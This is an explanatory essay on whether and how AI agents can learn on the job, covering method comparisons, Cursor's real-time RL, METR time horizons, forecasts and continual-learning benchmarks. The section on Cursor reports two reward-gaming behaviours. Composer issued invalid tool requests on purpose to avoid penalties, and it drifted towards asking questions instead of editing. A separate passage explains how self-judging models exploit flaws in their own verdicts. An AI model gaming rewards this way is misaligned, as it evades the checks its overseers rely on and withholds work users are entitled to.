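A deployed model has to acquire skills and drop beliefs that are no longer true. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on both, using Qwen3-8B, which has about 8 billion weights.

In the first experiment, the model learned to use tools, then to answer financial questions, then biology questions, with 500 training examples for each. Only self-distillation left the model at or above its starting score on all three. GEPA, which changes only the prompt, improved quickly on finance but lost almost all of that gain after the biology stage. An agent with frozen weights can therefore still lose what it has learned, because it can overwrite lessons stored in its prompt.

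The results were different when the model had to learn facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. With self-distillation, its score on facts that had stayed the same fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 out of 1. GRPO did best among the methods that update weights. GEPA learned more of the changed facts than any other method, but its score on the unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26.

The poor result for self-distillation may partly reflect the choice of teacher. The researchers used the model's previous version, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues used a model with the right example in its context. A teacher that has never seen the new fact will pull the student back towards the old fact.

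The comparison also covers In-place TTT, a form of test-time training that changes some of the model's weights as it reads and resets them before each new input. One task was to predict share prices from annual reports, which required learning a faint pattern over several years. In-place TTT never did better than the untrained model on this task, as expected, since each reset discarded whatever the model had learned. Test-time training with resets can substitute for a long context window, but an agent can't use it to learn a job. An agent could keep the changes instead, but Dorovatas and colleagues point out that these methods are then prone to forgetting as well.

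### Cursor's five-hour loop

The models in these experiments have between 1.3 and 8 billion weights, while leading open-weight models have hundreds of billions. Methods that protect a small model's abilities may not protect the much wider range of abilities in a frontier model. They might also work better in larger models, since self-distillation depends on learning from an example in context, and larger models tend to learn more from one.

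For large models in daily use, the best evidence comes from Cursor, which updates its programming model Composer from its customers' work. The company's own account, *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues), describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor releases a version of the model and collects billions of tokens of interaction with it. Software turns users' responses into rewards, and training adjusts all the weights. Cursor then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has got significantly worse.

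The company compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, but the company can repeat the cycle several times a day, so they can add up. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the later Composer 2.5 ranked third on an independent index of coding agents. Live training can't explain all of that result, because Composer 2.5 builds on the open weights of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and its main RL training took place in simulated environments.

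Learning from real users also caused problems. Cursor at first discarded training examples that contained invalid tool requests. Composer learned to make invalid requests deliberately when it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Without intervention, it would have edited less and less. Engineers noticed both behaviors and changed the rewards. An ordinary customer with a self-updating agent would have no such engineers, and a cautious agent that asks sensible questions might look like an improvement for quite a while.

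Cursor's loop shows that a company doesn't have to freeze a model for months after release, but it isn't an example of an agent learning one person's job. The rewards come from all users together, so training strengthens habits that suit most of them. If one team wants customers' names kept out of error messages and another wants them in, a model with one shared set of weights can't satisfy both unless its input identifies the team. Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring versions for particular organisations.

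### Separate weights for each customer

A single office gives an agent much less to learn from. Suppose Patel gives his agent 20 clear corrections a week. After six months it has 520, about as many as the Berkeley comparison used to teach one task. That might be enough for self-distillation if most of the corrections are finished examples, though Patel would be doing much of the editing himself. It would be far too little for Cursor's method, which needs large batches because users' reactions are noisy. Longer tasks make feedback rarer, but Jackson and colleagues expect it to become clearer too, because users will judge a complete result.

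Clearer feedback can still mislead. GRPO handled changed facts well but made share price predictions worse, because a sensible prediction often turns out wrong by chance. A good sales call or podcast clip can also fail by chance. *When Memories Get Good* says that a developer who updates a model during use currently usually gets either catastrophic forgetting or very small updates, for lack of useful data.

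Storage is easier to deal with. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes, so separate copies for a thousand customers would need 140 terabytes. If the customers shared the main model and each had a LoRA file 1% of its size, the files would need only 1.4 terabytes in total. But each customer would have to train a new file for each new model, which isn't necessary with notes.

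Privacy is a stronger reason to prefer notes. If a client asks a law firm to delete everything about her case, the firm can remove the relevant files. Training spreads a lesson over weights that also hold other lessons, and Dorovatas and colleagues note that removing one risks damaging the rest. The firm could return to an earlier version of the weights and repeat all later training without her case, if it had kept the data. If the developer trains one model on many customers' work, it also has to keep the model from repeating one firm's secrets to another.

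Separate weights also multiply the testing and safety checks that every update needs. Cursor tests one new model per cycle, while a developer with a thousand separately trained versions would have to test them all, and general tests might miss the damage a customer cares about. Transformer warns that with enough updates, even well-meaning users would probably make a model forget its original training. A customer might notice only when the agent handled a rare but important case worse than before.

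### Fast notes and slow weights

Many of these problems get smaller if the weights change less often. Dorovatas and colleagues propose keeping the weights fixed while the agent works and updating them when it is idle. The agent would then review what it has saved, train the general lessons into the core model, and compress or delete some of the saved material. These updates are supposed to improve the agent's skills, while particular facts stay outside the weights, where people can correct them.

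The charity's agent would keep the detail about this year's donors in its notes. If a hundred such notes showed that the director always wants the news before the sentiment, the agent could add that preference to its weights. It would have to tell lasting preferences from facts about a single year, and Dorovatas and colleagues leave open how it should decide what to consolidate and when. They present a proposal and report no experiments.

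*Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen et al., 2026) tested a related combination of prompt rewriting and RL, mostly on Qwen3-8B. The method first rewrites a set of four or eight prompts using written criticism of the model's attempts, then makes six RL updates to the weights while the model works with those prompts, and repeats. The prompts can hold task-specific information, so less of it has to be stored in the weights.

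The table compares this with RL alone. The ceilings are estimates of where accuracy would level off if training continued.

| Task | Ceiling, RL alone | Ceiling, prompts and RL | Steps to match RL's best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting what code will output | 43.0% | 47.4% | a third as many |
| Mathematics | 46.4% | 49.2% | about 70% as many |
| Checking claims against several documents | 17.3% | 25.0% | a third as many |

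The combined method also left the model better able to learn another task. After RL on mathematics, accuracy fell to about zero within 40 steps of further RL on checking claims. A model that had learned mathematics by the combined method then learned to check claims almost as well as one with no earlier training. In another run, the task changed every 200 steps. When predicting code was the second task, RL alone raised accuracy from 18.5% to 21.1%, while the combined method raised it to 39.8%.

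These results support dividing the work between text and weights. They are weaker evidence for consolidation, because Tiwari and colleagues don't move lessons from the prompts into the weights. Self-distillation does that, but Shenfeld and colleagues start from examples known to be good, and an agent's own notes often aren't. The combined method also relies on thousands of tasks with a score for each attempt. A developer can arrange this for mathematics, but a podcast producer can't for video editing.

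## Whether on-the-job learning is what holds agents back

In a comment on Patel's June 2025 essay at the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ryan Greenblatt argued that most useful tasks don't depend on an agent learning at work, whether through longer contexts, better notes or updated weights. He wrote that agents programming without supervision could not yet match a person given three hours for the task, and that they usually failed because they were bad at working as agents or were "generally dumb/confused".

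Nobody learns much about a company in three hours. If an agent does worse than a person who has had only three hours to learn, its main problem can't be that it lacks six months of experience.

Greenblatt thought Patel's podcast tasks might well be an exception. He agreed that learning on the job is very useful, and he doubted that AI would automate a large share of white-collar work without further progress, but he disagreed with Patel about which kind of progress was needed. He thought companies had not tried harder to make deployed models learn because they could still gain more, for less effort, by fixing other weaknesses.

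### Self-checking and sample efficiency

When Greenblatt compares learning at work with RL, he is thinking of the feedback people get from colleagues and the feedback they get by judging the results themselves. A developer could train an AI on both kinds, but Greenblatt gives two reasons why this currently works worse for models than for people.

Learning on the job depends partly on self-checking. A model that trains on its own verdicts will learn to exploit any flaw in them. A video-editing agent that slightly overrates fast cuts will make more of them, approve of the result and make more still. Its judgement therefore has to stay sound even as training steers it towards work it overrates, which is harder than being right on average.

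The other is sample efficiency. Greenblatt points out that people get more from each experience partly by working out what caused the result. This matters most when outside feedback is rare, as it is in most offices.

Greenblatt thinks both gaps are matters of degree. That is a fair answer to the claim that RL could never resemble human learning, but it leaves open how long closing the gaps will take. A difference of degree can be enormous. Cursor's model learns from hundreds of millions of requests a day, while a video editor learns from a few remarks a week.

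Greenblatt has a further argument that agents will become very capable before they learn as efficiently as people. He estimates the computation in a human lifetime at perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations, and in 2025 he expected training runs of 10²⁷ operations soon:

10²⁷ / (3 × 10²³) ≈ 3,300

A model that learned as much from the same amount of computation as the best people do could fit about 3,300 lifetimes of learning into one such run, and would be vastly superhuman almost at once. Greenblatt expects developers to automate AI research before they build such a model, by making up for poor sample efficiency with many practice environments, more computation where feedback is scarce, and far more data than any person sees. On this view, human-like learning comes near the end of AI development, and agents can do a great deal of valuable work without it.

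He also questions Patel's contrast between raw intelligence and the ability to learn from practice. Greenblatt counts learning speed as one part of intelligence. People who do well on short tests also tend to learn well over months, but AI systems are relatively worse at that kind of learning. This partly supports Patel's view, because a model's test results can make it look like a better employee than it would be.

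### From one hour to 27

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has the best-known measurements of the length of tasks that agents can complete. It pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time people took. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

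The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models reached up to 27 hours by November 2026 on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The one-hour and 27-hour figures come from different sets of tasks, so they don't fit that trend exactly. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

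This counts heavily against the objection for self-contained work. METR runs each task six times independently, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and the agent carries nothing from one run to the next. The tests therefore measure how well an agent performs on its first day (p₀ in the formula for Patel's argument), but not what it would gain from experience (g(t)). Greenblatt had put the limit below three hours in June 2025. Developers raised it about ninefold in a year and a half without giving agents any way to learn between tasks, much as he would have predicted.

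Agents have to learn during a long task. METR's example is debugging a complex system in which every fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems would not count as a thousand-hour task. So a horizon of 27 hours also supports Amodei's argument that a model can learn a good deal from its context.

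An employer also gets a better agent whenever the developer releases a new model. At METR's doubling time, six months multiply the horizon by

2^(6 / 3.6) ≈ 3.2

A new employee would have to improve quickly to keep up with that. But the new model still has only the information about the employer that someone has written down.

The exact number of hours is uncertain. Ajeya Cotra of METR notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that there are few long tasks and that the human times for them are more often guesses. METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this was much too low, but the November figure of 27 hours was close to her original prediction, at least on the new tasks.

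*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026), found that every change of method moved the doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons were less certain. If METR's human completion times were systematically off by as much as one person's time differs from another's, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The trend, which looks solid, matters more to the dispute over learning than the exact figure.

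### A newcomer's hours and an insider's

METR compares agents with people who have little or no background in the project, and its tasks are self-contained so that they are fair to both. METR therefore says that an eight-hour horizon corresponds to what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in eight hours, not to a day's work by someone who knows the job.

Suppose a newcomer takes k times as long over a task as someone who has worked at the firm for a year. An agent with a horizon of H newcomer hours can then handle about

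H / k

hours of the insider's work. If k is 1, as with a mathematics problem, 27 hours means 27 hours. If k is 5, it means less than five and a half. Even this is generous, because it assumes that a newcomer could finish the task at all by working longer. No amount of extra time would tell a new editor why Patel rejected a clip last spring.

METR gives other reasons not to read a horizon as a share of jobs that AI could take over. Its tasks are well specified and a program can score them, while most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. In its original study, agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, they did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it.

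Figures from inside the AI companies come closer to a comparison with insiders. In November 2026 OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed research tasks that its own staff had delegated to them, without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the results:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
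| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Staff may have become better at choosing what to delegate, so better models may not explain the whole increase. Still, these are real tasks, and the success rate on the shorter ones doubled in seven months.

The two October figures can be roughly converted into time horizons by assuming that the log-odds of success, ln[p / (1 − p)], fall by the same amount each time the task length doubles. The log-odds fall from −0.16 to −0.62 between the two figures. If the typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the agents would succeed half the time on tasks of about 2.2 hours and 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes. The 2.2-hour horizon is less than a tenth of METR's 27 hours.

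Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's internal figures with extrapolations from METR's, using an 80% success rate. The extrapolated horizon for the best model as of 1 September was 26.7 hours. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, so the horizon on real work would be about 12 minutes by OpenAI's figures and 9 minutes by Google's. When he compares the same models, the gaps shrink to 33 and 41 times.

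Naam concludes that influential forecasts badly overstate what AI can do on real work. The gap is large, but an 80% horizon is a harsh measure of delegated work. Naam answers the criticism that some of the tasks may be impossible. If 15% of the requests were impossible or too vague for anyone to carry out, an agent would have to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall (0.80 / 0.85 ≈ 0.94). Its horizon could then be a few minutes even if it worked as well as a good employee. Nobody at either company gave a human colleague the same requests under the same conditions, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the agents.

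Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the staff of Epoch AI, a research group. The six included the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, but none met Epoch's standard for employees. Epoch already understands these models well and still could not get employee-level work out of them. Patel would expect this result, but an agent might also fall short because it reasons badly or misses errors in its own work.

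### Failures that local knowledge would not fix

METR's tests of judgement help to tell these explanations apart. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Someone can judge an argument without knowing anything about METR's office, so months of experience there would hardly help. This supports Greenblatt's view that other weaknesses often hold agents back first.

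In another task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of them useful. The models may have lacked research judgement or knowledge of what METR had already tried and what it needed next, since a good design depends on both. The newest models were "borderline above the bar", while those of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Agents can therefore gain some of this ability from a new release, without doing the job first.

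OpenAI's results also vary by type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs trained models. An agent is equally new to the company in both cases, so the difference probably comes largely from the difficulty of the work, though the inference code may also contain more that only the people who wrote it understand.

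Better models will probably help more than better memory for work like this, but better memory may matter more for Patel's video editor. A model can already follow the interview and operate the editing software to some extent, but it lacks his taste. So Greenblatt's reply is strongest for tasks that a capable stranger could do, and it does little to answer Patel's own example.

### One model and many users

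A company that trains a worker gets one trained worker, but a developer can spread the cost of training a model over all its customers. Greenblatt calls this "learn once deploy many".

The Anthropic researcher Trenton Bricken made a strong version of this argument in a 2025 interview with Patel. He said that even if AI progress stopped, collecting data on white-collar tasks would be easy and valuable enough that AI should automate them within five years. His colleague Sholto Douglas made the same point.

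Patel answers that much of a job is too local to be worth a training run, and gives the example of one laboratory's slides. How far central training can go therefore depends on how much workplaces have in common. A bookkeeper's job is mostly the same everywhere because the law and a few software packages shape it. An AI developer could teach a model most of it once and leave the agent to look up the client's habits in last year's files. A chief of staff's job is largely knowing who in the building can get things done. Central training could teach a model what the job involves, but not who those people are in a particular workplace.

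Companies can also redesign the job. Mowshowitz expected them to build around what models do well instead of giving up when a model doesn't fit a role designed for a person. Rohit, another commentator he quotes, asked whether AI needs to provide human-like labour, or whether a different workflow could make good use of the labour it does provide.

The Rundown AI reports that in October, each OpenAI researcher's agents ran for a combined average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, and more than two thirds of the researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak, on average. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team for three months of access to the best agents. Yet the same agents failed at more than half of the tasks that take a person two to four hours.

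That is less odd than it sounds. Delegating a task saves time on average if

p × T > c

where p is the agent's chance of success, T is the time the person would have needed, and c is the time spent writing the request and checking the result. With p = 0.46, T = 3 hours and c = half an hour, the researcher saves almost 0.9 hours per task, although the agent usually fails. Learning on the job would raise p, but better tests and clearer requests lower c, and a company can have those now.

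A podcast could do something similar. The agent would suggest 20 clips, and an editor would pick three. The agent would never learn what makes a good clip, but the show might need one editor instead of three. Redesigning the work can therefore eliminate jobs even if the agent couldn't do any of those jobs on its own. Patel's claim that agents won't work as employees could still be right, but it matters less to anyone worried about employment.

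The method works only where checking is much quicker than doing the work. A person can judge a short clip in a minute, but a lawyer may have to repeat most of the research to check a legal opinion properly, so c is close to T and the time saving disappears. AI researchers are also unusually good at using these tools, and much of their work is code they can test. Even they criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop".

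### Whether automated research would bring the missing learning

Daniel Kokotajlo expects AI to provide the learning ability that agents lack by speeding up research. In a June 2025 comment on Patel's essay, he said he expected a superhuman programmer in early 2028 and flexible online learning later that year, although online learning might intuitively seem due in 2032.

Some evidence now supports the speed-up he predicted. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, according to a summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The uncertainty range was roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from growing.

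Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations. The Rundown AI also points out that the measured progress was on clearly defined tasks.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues put the speed-up due to AI at 1.7 times. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) says that METR's assessment moved their forecasts earlier more than any other evidence did. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that before 2029 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In November, all of them thought this would probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. But even in Kokotajlo's version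 of their forecasting model, the most aggressive one, a speed-up as large as 1.7 times by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance. If their model was that wrong in August, its new dates may also be well off.

A steady speed-up would not be enough for Kokotajlo's 2028 date. Treat the end of 2032 as the date for human-like learning at the old pace of research. In early December 2026, that is about 6.1 years away. If research runs a times as fast, the wait is

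6.1 / a

With a = 1.7, the wait is 3.6 years, until the middle of 2030. For it to finish at the end of 2028, a would have to average about 2.9 from now on. So Kokotajlo needs the speed-up to keep growing, as he predicts it will.

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own development, thinks it may not grow that much (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). He now expects full automation of AI research sooner than he did before. He says the twofold speed-up rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power would hold research back. But such a shortage could still appear later, and some new algorithms may emerge only with larger training runs.

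The calculation also assumes that research on continual learning speeds up as much as the rest. Much of it could, because researchers can test a new method on simulated jobs where they know the right answers. It is harder to test whether an agent has learned a client's taste over six months. Researchers could replay records of old work, but these don't show how the client would have reacted to the agent's choices. Automated researchers might therefore invent a good method quickly but take much longer to learn whether it works in an ordinary office.

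As of September 2026, people also still set OpenAI's research priorities and judged which results to pursue. That month, *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### How the dated forecasts stand

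Most of the forecasts in this dispute have not yet reached their deadlines. Transformer reported in January 2026 that Sholto Douglas expected continual learning to be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. The table lists his prediction with the others as of early December 2026.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What should happen | By when | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas and Bricken | 2025 | Reliable agents that use computers, able to do someone's taxes | End of 2026 | Weeks left |
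| Douglas | By January 2026 | A satisfying solution to continual learning | End of 2026 | Not met by Patel's standard |
| Amodei | February 2026 | Roughly even odds that a model matches an editor with six months' experience | One to three years | Open until February 2029 |
| Patel | June 2025 | Even odds that AI does a small firm's taxes from start to finish | 2028 | Open |
| Kokotajlo | June 2025 | Even odds of flexible online learning | End of 2028 | Open; his related forecasts have moved earlier |
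| Patel | June 2025 | Even odds that AI learns any white-collar job as a person does | 2032 | Open; he now expects superintelligence by 2030 |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | Agents that can work like employees | About a decade | Open |

Douglas didn't say what would count as satisfying. Someone with modest expectations might accept agents that tidy their own notes between sessions and Cursor's frequent updates, both of which are real progress. But with less than four weeks of 2026 left, there is still no solution that would satisfy Patel. He was still calling on-the-job learning the next big breakthrough in June, and in November he said that GPT-6 couldn't be his video editor.

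For the tax forecast, Patel wants an agent to do what a competent manager could do in a week, including finding receipts on various websites, emailing people for missing invoices and sending in the form. He doubted that this would come by the end of 2026 because developers had little data on how people use computers, and because an agent might have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had done the job right. These reasons have little to do with learning on the job. Mowshowitz replied that people can check most steps separately and that nearly all of them come up often, so developers can train models on each one. He said he would bet on earlier dates than Patel's for both taxes and on-the-job learning. If an agent does the taxes well in 2027, that will show progress in using computers and doing long tasks, but Patel could still be right about the video editor.

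Patel's best-known estimate can't be tested directly, because it assumed a halt in AI progress that didn't happen. He wrote in June 2025 that less than 25% of white-collar employment would go away "if AI progress totally stalls today". If half of all office jobs disappeared by 2030, he could attribute the losses to newer models. If hardly any did, that wouldn't prove him right, because companies may be slow to change. Bricken's claim about the next five years assumed the same halt, so it can't be tested directly either.

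A company could test the idea on a small scale by taking a model from mid-2025, spending several years building tools, tests and training data around it, and seeing how much of the company's office work it could take over. No company has much reason to do this while better models come out every few months.

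## How to test whether an agent learns on the job

Most of these forecasts will take years to resolve, and some could come true or fail for reasons unrelated to learning. A controlled test can show much sooner whether an agent gets better at a job by doing it. An ordinary score doesn't show this improvement, because an agent that does 90% of its tasks correctly may have been just as good on its first day. In the notation used for Patel's argument, the dispute is about g(t), but a score measures the sum p₀ + g(t).

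### Recalling a conversation and acting on it

Memory tests seem closer to what is needed. Many, such as LoCoMo and LongMemEval, question an agent about a long history of conversations. *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2026) divides memory into four abilities: finding a stored fact, learning new behaviour from examples, understanding a long text as a whole, and dropping facts that later ones contradict. The paper classifies LoCoMo and LongMemEval as testing only the first. Its own test covers all four, but it measures learning with exercises such as sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories after seeing labelled examples. The charity's agent could do well on all these tests and correctly report what the director said about donor letters, but still write another cheerful letter.

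*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can use what they remember. Its 701 tasks average about seven sessions each, and later sessions depend on earlier ones. In one shopping task, the agent buys a compact soundbar and later has to choose a wall mount for the television. The instructions say that a compact soundbar goes with an articulating mount, not a low-profile one. An agent with its full history in context bought the right mount. Another agent searched its history by keyword, found the compatibility rules but not the record of the soundbar, and bought the wrong mount.

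He et al. describe current memory systems as nearly perfect on recall tests such as LoCoMo, but the same kinds of system did badly on this test. The table gives the range across 13 combinations of model and memory.

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Tasks completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Buying six products that fit together | 150 | 0–12% |
| Planning a trip as more travellers join | 270 | 0% |
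| Web searches that add one condition at a time | 221 | 2–28% |
| Mathematical derivations from research papers | 40 | 11–25% |
| Physics derivations from research papers | 20 | 25–60% |

Strict scoring accounts for part of this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 79% of its purchases correctly but completed only 12% of the shopping tasks. If its errors had been independent, it would have got all six purchases right only about 24% of the time (0.79⁶).

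Poor memory isn't the only cause either. He and colleagues gave agents the correct results of every earlier session, along with short notes on how to reach them. Success in mathematics rose from 26% to about 42%, but success in trip planning rose only from zero to 5%, even though the agents had nearly everything worth remembering. *Harness the Memory* (2026) reran the trip planning with a small model, Qwen3-8B. Every memory design scored between 2.6% and 4.0%, even with partial credit, so the test was too hard to distinguish good memory from bad.

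MemoryArena shows that an agent can recall information well and still fail to use it well. But its shopping and travel tasks mostly require an agent to carry facts forward, such as which soundbar it bought, rather than to get better at shopping or planning trips. Its main results also don't include a run in which the agent loses its memory between sessions, so they don't show how much the memory contributed.

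### What a fair test needs

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent improves over a series of tasks. The tasks in each series must share a hidden structure, such as the layout of a codebase or the habits of a poker opponent. The agent must not have been able to learn this structure in training, and its first scores must be well below the maximum so that it has room to improve. It also needs feedback, such as an error message or a failed test, and what it learns in earlier tasks must be useful in later ones. For comparison, the testers run a second copy of the agent on the same tasks, resetting it before each one.

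Most existing benchmarks can't meet these conditions, even if their problems are arranged in a series. Their designers chose varied, independent problems, so solving one helps little with the next.

It is difficult to design a test that an agent can't pass using knowledge from training, because models have read about almost everything. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using invented text games with perverse rules. In one game, a player gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch, and working hard achieves nothing. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a series of machine-learning problems and renames well-known datasets so that agents can't recognise them and apply published solutions.

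Games with perverse rules test learning cleanly, but they are unlike a normal workplace. Most of what a new employee learns fits with what she already knows about offices, which helps her learn it. A model might therefore learn a real job faster than it learns these games. Asawa and colleagues aimed for more realistic tasks and had two or three specialists review each one.

### Forty questions about a database

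In one task, for example, the agent answers 40 questions about a database of Amazon products and reviews, covering office products, electronics and musical instruments. It doesn't get a description of the database. The column names are abbreviations such as "prc" for price and "vrf" for verified purchases. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. One column contains an out-of-date average rating, and only 30% of office products have an entry in it.

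For each question, the agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries before it answers. A wrong answer scores zero, and a correct one scores

1 − (queries used / 15)

For question 8, the agent must count the verified purchases in electronics. An agent that has noted the right table and column needs one query and scores 14/15, or about 0.93. A reset copy might need three queries to find them again and would score 0.80.

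After question 20, the testers change the database. They add a column of updated electronics prices but leave the old one in place. They also split the review dates for musical instruments into separate columns for year and month, and delete 30% of the original dates. An agent that reuses its old queries may get a plausible but wrong number and no error message. It has to work out from its wrong answers that something has changed. The reset copy has no old queries to reuse, so it may do better than the experienced agent for a few questions.

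### Calculating the gain

The gain on a task is the score of the agent that keeps its experience (the stateful run) minus the score of the reset copy (the stateless run). A hard question lowers both scores, so differences in difficulty largely cancel out. To compare tasks with different scales, Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (stateful − stateless) / (maximum − stateless)

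Suppose the stateful agent averages 0.55 on the database questions, the reset copy averages 0.40 and the maximum is 1. Then

(0.55 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.25

so the agent has achieved 25% of the possible improvement. If all its answers were correct, it would have cut its average from 9 queries per question to 6.75.

Even a perfect learner would not reach 100% here, because the maximum assumes no exploratory queries and an agent that knows the whole database usually still needs one to look up the number. At one query per question, it would average 0.93, for a normalised gain of 89%. For some other tasks, the maximum is an estimate. In poker, for example, it comes from simulating an expert who knows each opponent's strategy.

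The gain has to be read alongside the score, because a weak baseline can make the gain look impressive. In a task about predicting patients' survival, the system with the largest gain also had the lowest score. Its reset copy did so badly that the stateful agent could improve a great deal and still do worse than simply giving the average survival rate for every group of patients.

A strong baseline causes the opposite problem. If the reset copy averages 0.95, an increase to 0.97 counts as a normalised gain of 40%, although hardly anyone would notice the difference. Chance also matters more, because a fall to 0.90 counts as −100%. On each task, Asawa and colleagues ran every stateful agent except Codex five times, but each reset copy only once. A lucky or unlucky baseline run therefore shifts the gain, and their error margins don't reflect this.

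What the reset copy may read also matters. At a real company, a fair reset copy would get the handbook and last year's files every morning, because any new worker would get them. Without them, the gain would include a lot of information that nobody needs to learn by doing the job.

### Stability and plasticity

An agent has to keep what it has learned (stability) and adapt when things change (plasticity). Asawa and colleagues divide the normalised gain between the two. Gains on the first task after a change count towards stability, because the agent has only its earlier experience to rely on. The first task of the series also counts towards stability, and the gain there should be about zero. Gains on all other tasks count towards plasticity.

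In the database example, the average gain of 0.15 over 40 questions adds up to 6, and the total room for improvement is 40 × 0.60 = 24. Suppose the agent trusts its old notes on question 21 and scores zero, while the reset copy scores 0.40. Then

stability = −0.40 / 24 ≈ −1.7%

plasticity = (6 + 0.40) / 24 ≈ 26.7%

and the two add up to 25%. Stability in this task depends almost entirely on one question, so it can't get much above 2.5% even for an agent that remembers everything useful. A small figure doesn't mean that the agent forgot. The label "plasticity" is also rather loose, since it covers an agent that notes a column name on question 2 and uses it on question 15, which most people would call remembering.

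The poker task is a better test of retention because old opponents return. The agent plays 20 hands against an opponent who calls every bet, then 30 against an aggressive one, then meets the first opponent again. An agent that remembers the first opponent should adjust faster the second time.

### Slopes and early solutions

Li and colleagues measure learning without a reset copy. Agents play each game five or ten times, and the researchers fit a straight line to the scores:

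score on attempt t ≈ a + b × t

The slope b is the average improvement per attempt. An agent that scores 20, 35, 50, 60 and 60 has a slope of 10.5 points. A second measure, called "learning gain", is the average of the last few scores minus the average of the first few. Here it is 32.5 points, using two scores at each end. It compares an agent's later scores with its earlier scores, not with those of a reset copy.

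An agent's scores can rise over a series of tasks because the later tasks are easier. Li and colleagues check for this by including an agent that forgets everything between attempts. If its scores rise too, the games are getting easier or it is having a lucky run. Asawa and colleagues change the order of tasks between runs where the task allows it. Measuring learning by the slope of the scores also favours agents that start badly. An agent that scores 95 on its first attempt has almost no room to improve, and one that works out the rules during its first game may look as if it never learned.

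Repeating the same game also lets an agent memorise the moves that worked without understanding why. Half of the games therefore change their details between attempts but keep the same rules. In one, the agent chooses dishes for a king with hidden tastes. The menu changes between attempts, so to keep choosing well the agent has to learn the king's tastes rather than just learn to order the first dish.

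For research work, when an agent finds a good solution matters as well as how good it is. Qin and colleagues give each agent a time limit B, usually 30 minutes, and track the best solution so far:

early-solution score = (1/B) ∫₀ᴮ best(t) dt

where best(t) is the hidden test score of the best solution the agent has submitted by time t, or zero if it has none. Suppose an agent with experience reaches 0.8 after 6 minutes, its reset copy reaches 0.8 after 15, and neither improves further. Their early-solution scores are

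0.8 × 24/30 = 0.64 and 0.8 × 15/30 = 0.40

The difference is 24 points on a 100-point scale, although both end with equally good solutions. Saving nine minutes may be valuable, but it doesn't show that experience made the agent a better researcher.

### Old files or new insight

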